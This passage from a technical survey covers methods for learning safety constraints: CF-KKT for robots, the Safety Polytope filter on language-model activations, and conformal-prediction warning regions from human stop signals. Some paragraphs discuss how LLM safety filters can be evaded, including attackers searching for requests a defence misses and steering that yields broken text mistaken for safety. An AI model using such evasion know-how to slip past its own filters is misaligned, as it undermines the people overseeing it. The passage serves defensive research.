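With deviations alone, the network classified every state as unsafe, and the resulting robots earned almost no reward. The network still ranked states well, with an average AUC of 0.778, slightly above the full method's 0.749. With the KKT penalties alone, it averaged an AUC of 0.564, not much better than guessing, and was usually too permissive. So the deviations mostly determine how the network ranks states, and the KKT penalties help place the boundary between safe and unsafe.

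HalfCheetah is the exception, with an AUC of 0.976 from the KKT penalties alone. The paper's only comparison with online ICRL uses this robot and this partial version of the method, so the favourable result may not carry over to other tasks.

The table also shows that a robot can become safer even when the learned constraint is inaccurate. On the joint-speed Ant task, CF-KKT cut violations by 81%, yet its network ranks a safe and an unsafe state in the wrong order 38% of the time. The network may mainly keep transitions that look like the expert's, which would make the policy safer even if the network had learned little about joint speeds. A policy trained only to copy the 50,000 expert transitions would help test this, but the comparison doesn't include one.

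Unlike the 2019 method, CF-KKT doesn't guarantee anything about individual states. It trains one network to minimize a sum of penalties, so it can both accept unsafe states and reject safe ones. For the Hopper, it accepted 24% of the transitions when 45% were safe, so it wrongly rejected at least 21% of all transitions. That figure is higher if any of the accepted transitions were unsafe.

### Learning the reward as well

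The KKT penalties are computed from the slope of the reward, and the deviations from its value. Zhang, Chou and Chiu tested what happens when a neural network replaces the reward formula. Because a network can predict rewards accurately and still get their slopes wrong, they trained one network to match only the reward values and another to match the true slopes as well.

Matching the slopes reduced violations on all five tasks, for example from 133.5 to 51.1 on HalfCheetah. But the true slopes come from the formula that the network is supposed to replace, so only the version without slope matching tests an unknown reward. That version of CF-KKT loses its safety advantage over ICSDICE on two of the five tasks, with 89.4 violations compared with 82.3 on the joint-speed Ant task and 133.5 compared with 83.0 on HalfCheetah.

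## Learning from labelled examples: language model activations and robot failures

Most of the methods so far infer what is unsafe from an expert's choices, so they need a near-optimal expert and usually need to know the expert's reward as well. If people can recognise unsafe examples, the learner can use their labels instead, which requires neither a near-optimal expert nor a known reward.

### Activations and facets

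A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces an activation vector for every token, a list of often thousands of numbers that encodes what the model has computed about the text up to that point. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) treat these vectors as constraint states and learn which region of them corresponds to safe text. They call their method SaP (Safety Polytope).

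A small network, the encoder, first turns an activation into a list of features z. The safe set is then a polytope in the space of features, with flat faces known as facets:

**φₖ · z ≤ ξₖ for every facet k**

The weights φₖ set a facet's direction, and the threshold ξₖ sets its position.

Training needs both safe and unsafe examples. It penalises a safe example unless it is inside every facet by at least a margin m, and an unsafe example unless it is outside at least one facet by at least m. Suppose there are two features, the facets are x ≤ 3 and y ≤ 2, and m = 1. A safe example at (2.5, 0.5) is only 0.5 inside the first facet, so it pushes that facet outwards. An unsafe example at (3.4, 1) is only 0.4 outside the same facet, so it pushes it inwards. No threshold on x gives both examples their full margin, because the threshold would have to be at least 3.5 for the safe one and at most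 2.4 for the unsafe one. Training can still tilt the facet, or change the encoder so that the two examples move apart.

An unsafe example only has to violate one facet's constraint. The box method encoded this same either-or condition with integer variables, whereas SaP uses gradient descent, which handles far more data but may settle on a poor fit. The training objective also includes a term that spreads the unsafe examples across the facets, because otherwise a few facets might account for all of them.

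The safe set is convex in the feature space, so adding facets cannot exclude a point between two safe ones. The encoder matters because it can rearrange the activations so that a convex region fits them.

### Moving an activation back inside

To test a new activation, SaP encodes it and checks each facet. In the example, (4, 1) violates the first facet's constraint by 1, so SaP classifies it as unsafe. SaP then changes the activation in small gradient-descent steps that reduce the violation. If we ignore the encoder, each step moves the point to the left, and it becomes safe at (3, 1). With an encoder, the gradient has to pass back through the encoder to the original activation. The language model then continues from the changed activation, and its weights stay the same throughout.

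This puts the activation inside the learned region, but that region may be wrong, and an activation that no real text would produce may lead to nonsense. Chen and colleagues report that SaP detects unethical inputs, makes attempts to misuse the models succeed less often, and preserves the models' ordinary abilities. SaP helps preserve those abilities by leaving the weights unchanged and altering nothing when an activation is already inside the polytope. However, a harmless request whose activation falls outside the polytope can still get a worse answer.

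An average attack success rate can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose nine of ten ways of misusing a model always fail against a defence and the tenth always works. The average success rate is only 10%, but someone who tries all ten will succeed.

### What the facets represent

Chen and colleagues found that different facets came to respond to different kinds of harm, although the training labels marked each text only as safe or unsafe. People can inspect what each facet responds to, which they can't do with a single safety score. The number of facets need not match the number of distinct ideas about safety in the model.

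*Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (Uehara, Imai and colleagues, 2026) examines how many facets are needed. The original SaP experiments tested 1 to 60 facets on BeaverTails, a dataset of text labelled with 14 categories of harm. Resistance to misuse levelled off at about 20 to 30 facets, and classification accuracy at about 30 to 40. Uehara and colleagues instead trained a separate polytope for each category. With random starting directions, the best number of facets for a category ranged from 5 to 25 on Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model. For discrimination and violence, adding facets mostly produced near copies of existing ones and left accuracy almost unchanged.

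They then replaced the encoder with a sparse autoencoder. This network rewrites an activation as a longer list of features, mostly zeros, from which a second network can rebuild the original. They grouped the unsafe examples into clusters and started training with one facet pointing at each cluster. Two facets were now the best choice for 10 of the 14 categories on the small model. On a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, two were best for 12 of the 13 categories that had results, with accuracies between 94.9% and 99.0%.

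On the small model, this simplicity came with lower accuracy. Averaging the 14 categories in Uehara and colleagues' table gives 88.4% for the best random start and 86.8% for the sparse autoencoder, and for child abuse the accuracy fell from 93.1% to 83.3%. They had no random-start results for the larger model, so its higher accuracy may be due more to the model than to the new encoder.

Uehara and colleagues also tried replacing flat facets with cones. A state is unsafe if it lies within some angle of a cone's axis, and at 90 degrees the cone becomes an ordinary facet. On the larger model, the best average accuracy with cones was 96.7%, about the same as the 97.0% that flat facets average in the paper's table. All these figures come from test examples that resemble the training data. They leave resistance to misuse for later work, so two facets may be enough to classify ordinary examples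 but too few to stop someone who is trying to get past them.

Two facets also take 32,770 numbers to describe, because each facet needs a threshold and one weight for each of the sparse autoencoder's 16,384 features. Fitting that many numbers takes a lot of labels, whereas the box around the arm's hand pose has only twelve numbers to fit.

### Later comparisons

*BarrierSteer* (2026) presents SaP as its closest predecessor and uses it as a main baseline. Like SaP, it learns constraints on activations from safety labels, but it enforces them with control barrier functions, which Yang and Sibai used for their safety filters. *BarrierSteer* aims to improve on SaP's linear facets and on its corrections, which take repeated gradient steps. Its abstract reports fewer successful attempts at misuse and better results than existing methods. The developers of the newer method made this comparison themselves,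 so an independent test would carry more weight.

Work on other steering methods shows that a drop in harmful answers isn't enough evidence of safety by itself. *REINS* (2026) sorts answers to harmful requests into four groups, one of which is degenerate text. In its tests on a small Qwen3.5 model, an earlier method called Refusal-SAE reduced harmful answers from 90.3% to 65.0%. But refusals also fell, from 3.7% to 2.3%, and degenerate text rose from 0.3% to 19.0%. The increase in degenerate text accounts for about three quarters of the apparent gain in safety.

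Steering doesn't always damage the text. *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (2025) sorted its steered answers into similar categories and found that 91.2% were explicit refusals and only 2.8% were incoherent or cut short. Neither experiment tested SaP, but SaP's gradient steps could damage the text in the same way, so a fair test would count broken answers separately.

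### Stop signals from a person

When the failures are robot crashes, the learner may have only a few dozen examples. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) show a person recordings or simulations of a robot and ask the person to stop any run that becomes unsafe. The robot's state when the person stops the run is an error state. Runs that the person lets finish count as safe.

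The person doesn't have to steer the robot or explain why they stopped it. They can stop a run before anything goes wrong, for example when a collision looks imminent, and the learned region then reflects that caution. The robot can use any policy, including a bad one.

The learner scores each new state by its distance to the nearest recorded error state, so a low score means that the robot is in a state similar to a past failure. A score below a set threshold triggers a warning. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets this threshold so that the share of failures missed stays below a chosen rate ε.

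### Setting the threshold from ranked distances

Suppose a person has stopped a quadcopter on nine flights along a corridor, at 2.0, 2.2, 2.5, 2.9, 3.4, 4.0, 4.1, 4.8 and 6.4 metres from one end. We want to miss at most 20% of future failures.

1. For each error state, find the distance to the nearest other error state. In order of position, these distances are 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 1.6.
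2. Rank them from smallest to largest: 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 1.6.
3. With N error states, calculate k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Here k = 10 × 0.8 = 8.
4. Use the k-th distance as the threshold. The eighth is 0.7.
5. Warn whenever the quadcopter is within 0.7 metres of any recorded error state.

A different choice of ε changes only the rank:

| Chosen miss rate | Rank k | Threshold | Warning region |
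|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7 | 0.5 m | 1.5–5.3 m and 5.9–6.9 m |
| 20% | 8 | 0.7 m | 1.3–5.5 m and 5.7–7.1 m |
| 10% | 9 | 1.6 m | 0.4–8.0 m |

A low miss rate can lead to many more warnings. In the last row, one isolated failure at 6.4 metres more than doubles the threshold, and the robot would now give warnings along most of the corridor. A miss rate below 10% is impossible with nine failures, because it would need a tenth distance.

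The argument for the 20% row is based on the assumption that the nine recorded failures and the next one are independent draws from the same distribution. Each of the ten has a distance to the nearest of the other nine. Because all ten are drawn in the same way, the new failure's distance is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth, so it is among the eight smallest with a probability of at least 80%.

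Step 1 measures the recorded failures only against each other, before the new one has happened. Adding it as a tenth point could shorten their distances but never lengthen them, so the threshold from step 1 is never too small. Feldman and colleagues prove this, which lets them use every failure both to define the region and to set its threshold. The more common version of conformal prediction has to hold back some failures to set the threshold.

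Data from safe runs can make the warning region tighter. The score becomes the distance to the nearest unsafe state minus the distance to the nearest safe one, and the threshold comes from the same ranking. With squared distances, the warning region is a union of polytopes, one for each failure, with up to one face for each safe state. The data determine the shapes, so nobody has to choose the number of polytopes or solve a mixed-integer program.

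### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee holds for any similarity measure, any distribution of failures and any number of dimensions. It limits missed failures but not false alarms. A measure that gave every pair of states the same distance would still satisfy it, but every state would trigger a warning. The problem high dimensions cause is therefore false alarms, because a poor measure can't distinguish a state near a failure from a typical one.

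The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of failures the learner might have collected, so one unlucky set can produce a region that misses more than a fraction ε of failures. Feldman and colleagues show that, if distances never tie, the average share of failures covered is at most 2/(N + 1) above the target, or about 8 percentage points with 25 failures. On average, then, the region isn't much more cautious than the user asked for.

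The guarantee extends from single states to whole flights, even though consecutive states of a flight depend on each other. Each unsafe flight ends in one error state, and a warning there is enough to count as a success. A warning can therefore meet the guarantee but come only when the person would have stopped the flight. If the person stops flights late, this can be too late to help.

The strongest assumption is that future failures come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. A new policy, different starting points or a stricter person can all break it. Feldman and colleagues limit the damage using the total variation distance d, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event. The share of failures covered is then at least

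**1 − ε − (N/(N + 1))·(2d − d²).**

The theorem states this as an upper limit, but the proof gives a lower limit. With N = 25, ε = 0.1 and d = 0.1, the guaranteed share drops from 90% to about 72%, so a fairly small change can weaken the guarantee considerably.

They tested this in simulation by changing how often a quadcopter started on each side of a room, and therefore which pillars it hit. They collected 25 failures and set ε to 5%. When a quarter or half of the starts during data collection were in the upper half of the room, the miss rate stayed near 5% for every mix of starts in the tests. When none were, the data contained no collisions with the upper pillars, and the miss rate rose sharply as those collisions became more common in the tests.

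If two people label the flights, the region learned from each person's labels should cover about 1 − ε of the other's failures. If it doesn't, the two people probably disagree about what is unsafe, and the learner can keep both regions and warn in either.

### Tests of the warning system

The main simulation uses a quadcopter with a nine-dimensional state and a controller that has no information about the four obstacles in the room. The quadcopter crashed in 52% of the recorded flights, and the simulator labelled the crashes automatically. With 25 failures and ε = 0.2, none of 50 test flights with the warning system ended in a collision. The guarantee allows unwarned failures in about 10% of flights (0.2 × 52%), so this result was better than required. The system also gave frequent warnings, as it should when the controller crashes so often.

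Feldman and colleagues then repeated the experiment 20 times, with new data each time and 500 test flights. The share of flights that failed without a warning stayed within the limit for every ε they tried. Using both safe and unsafe states gave fewer false alarms than using either alone. Using distance from safe flights alone did especially badly, because a new starting point can be far from every recorded flight and still be harmless.

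They also compared it with a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network. To give these a controlled miss rate, they had to set aside 10 of the 25 failures, which left 15 for training. The nearest-neighbour method did about as well as a random forest that gave failures and safe states equal total weight, and it beat all the others. With so few failures, a simple rule is at most slightly worse than more flexible models, though this may change with more data.

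A second simulation had a much larger constraint space. A neural network flew a quadcopter towards a gate using camera images, and one of the researchers watched 200 flights and stopped 45 that seemed unlikely to pass through it. Each stored image had 50 × 50 pixels in three colours, or 7,500 numbers. Feldman and colleagues used four methods to compress each image to 400 numbers, and fitted the warning system to 30 unsafe and 100 safe flights.

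Over 20 random splits of the data, the average miss rate was below ε with all four kinds of compression. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images vary most, and a nonlinear version of it gave fewer false alarms than a neural network trained on the same flights or the pretrained image model CLIP. A check took between 0.4 and 23.8 milliseconds on average. The researchers trained the compression only on safe flights, because the guarantee no longer holds if the compression learns from the failures that set the threshold.

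### Steering around the warning region

Having a planner treat the warning region as an obstacle undermines the guarantee. The region covers the places where the old controller failed. A controller that avoids those places takes new paths and fails in new places that the region does not cover.

Feldman and colleagues therefore let the original controller run until its planned path enters the warning region. A backup controller then steers towards the nearest recorded flight that stayed safe and outside the region, and returns control once the danger has passed. The robot's behaviour does not change before the first warning, so the guarantee still applies until then.

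They compared four approaches over 50 simulated flights each, with 25 recorded failures and ε = 0.1:

| Controller | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Original | 52% |
| Learned safety score with a recovery policy | 50% |
| Always avoid the region | 32% |
| Avoid it, with a smaller penalty for entering | 30% |
| Switch to a recorded safe flight | 14% |

The two controllers that avoided the region collided mostly near the corners of the obstacles. The learned safety score comes from an earlier method that is normally trained on several hundred failures and then improves through further practice, so training it on only 25 put it at a disadvantage.

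If the backup controller never failed, the collision rate would be at most ε times the original rate, or 5.2%. The rate in this test was 14%. In a larger comparison, with 20 sets of data and 500 flights for each ε, the backup method came close to the predicted rate, and the alternatives improved little as ε fell. Feldman and colleagues call the prediction a heuristic because no theorem covers what happens after the switch.

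For the tests on a real quadcopter, one of the researchers watched 100 simulated flights and stopped 52, for example because the quadcopter flew too low over a table or through a ladder. Setting ε to 0.096 gave a predicted failure rate of 0.096 × 52%, or 5%. The quadcopter then made 30 real flights, five for each of six start and goal pairs. It flew higher over the table, went around the ladder and didn't get stuck near the gate.

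The real flights occasionally entered the warning region, which the modified controller didn't do in simulation. Feldman and colleagues suggest errors in estimating the quadcopter's state and differences between the simulated and real dynamics as possible causes. Thirty flights are too few to check a 5% failure rate, since a controller that failed 5% of the time would complete all 30 safely about 21% of the time.

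### Facets and neighbours compared

SaP assumes a shape for the safe region and needs many labels to fit it, but a facet can then classify activations far from any example, because SaP treats everything beyond it as unsafe. The warning region covers only points near its examples. In the corridor with a 0.7-metre threshold, it gives no warning at 9 metres, even if everything past 6 metres is dangerous. The quadcopter's missing pillars show the same limitation in a larger space.

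Only the warning region has a guaranteed miss rate, but the guarantee comes from the ranking step, which would work with facets too. Someone could hold back 999 unsafe texts, calculate the largest amount by which each one breaks any facet, and lower the alarm threshold until 990 of them set it off. The probability of missing the next unsafe text from the same source would then be at most 1%. The number of harmless texts that set off the alarm would still depend on the facets.

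The condition "from the same source" is harder to meet for a language model than for a quadcopter. A person trying to misuse a model looks for requests that its defences miss, while the pillars a quadcopter must avoid don't move to where it lacks data. A miss rate measured on earlier attempts is therefore a poor guide to how often the filter will miss requests from someone who has studied it and chosen a new approach.
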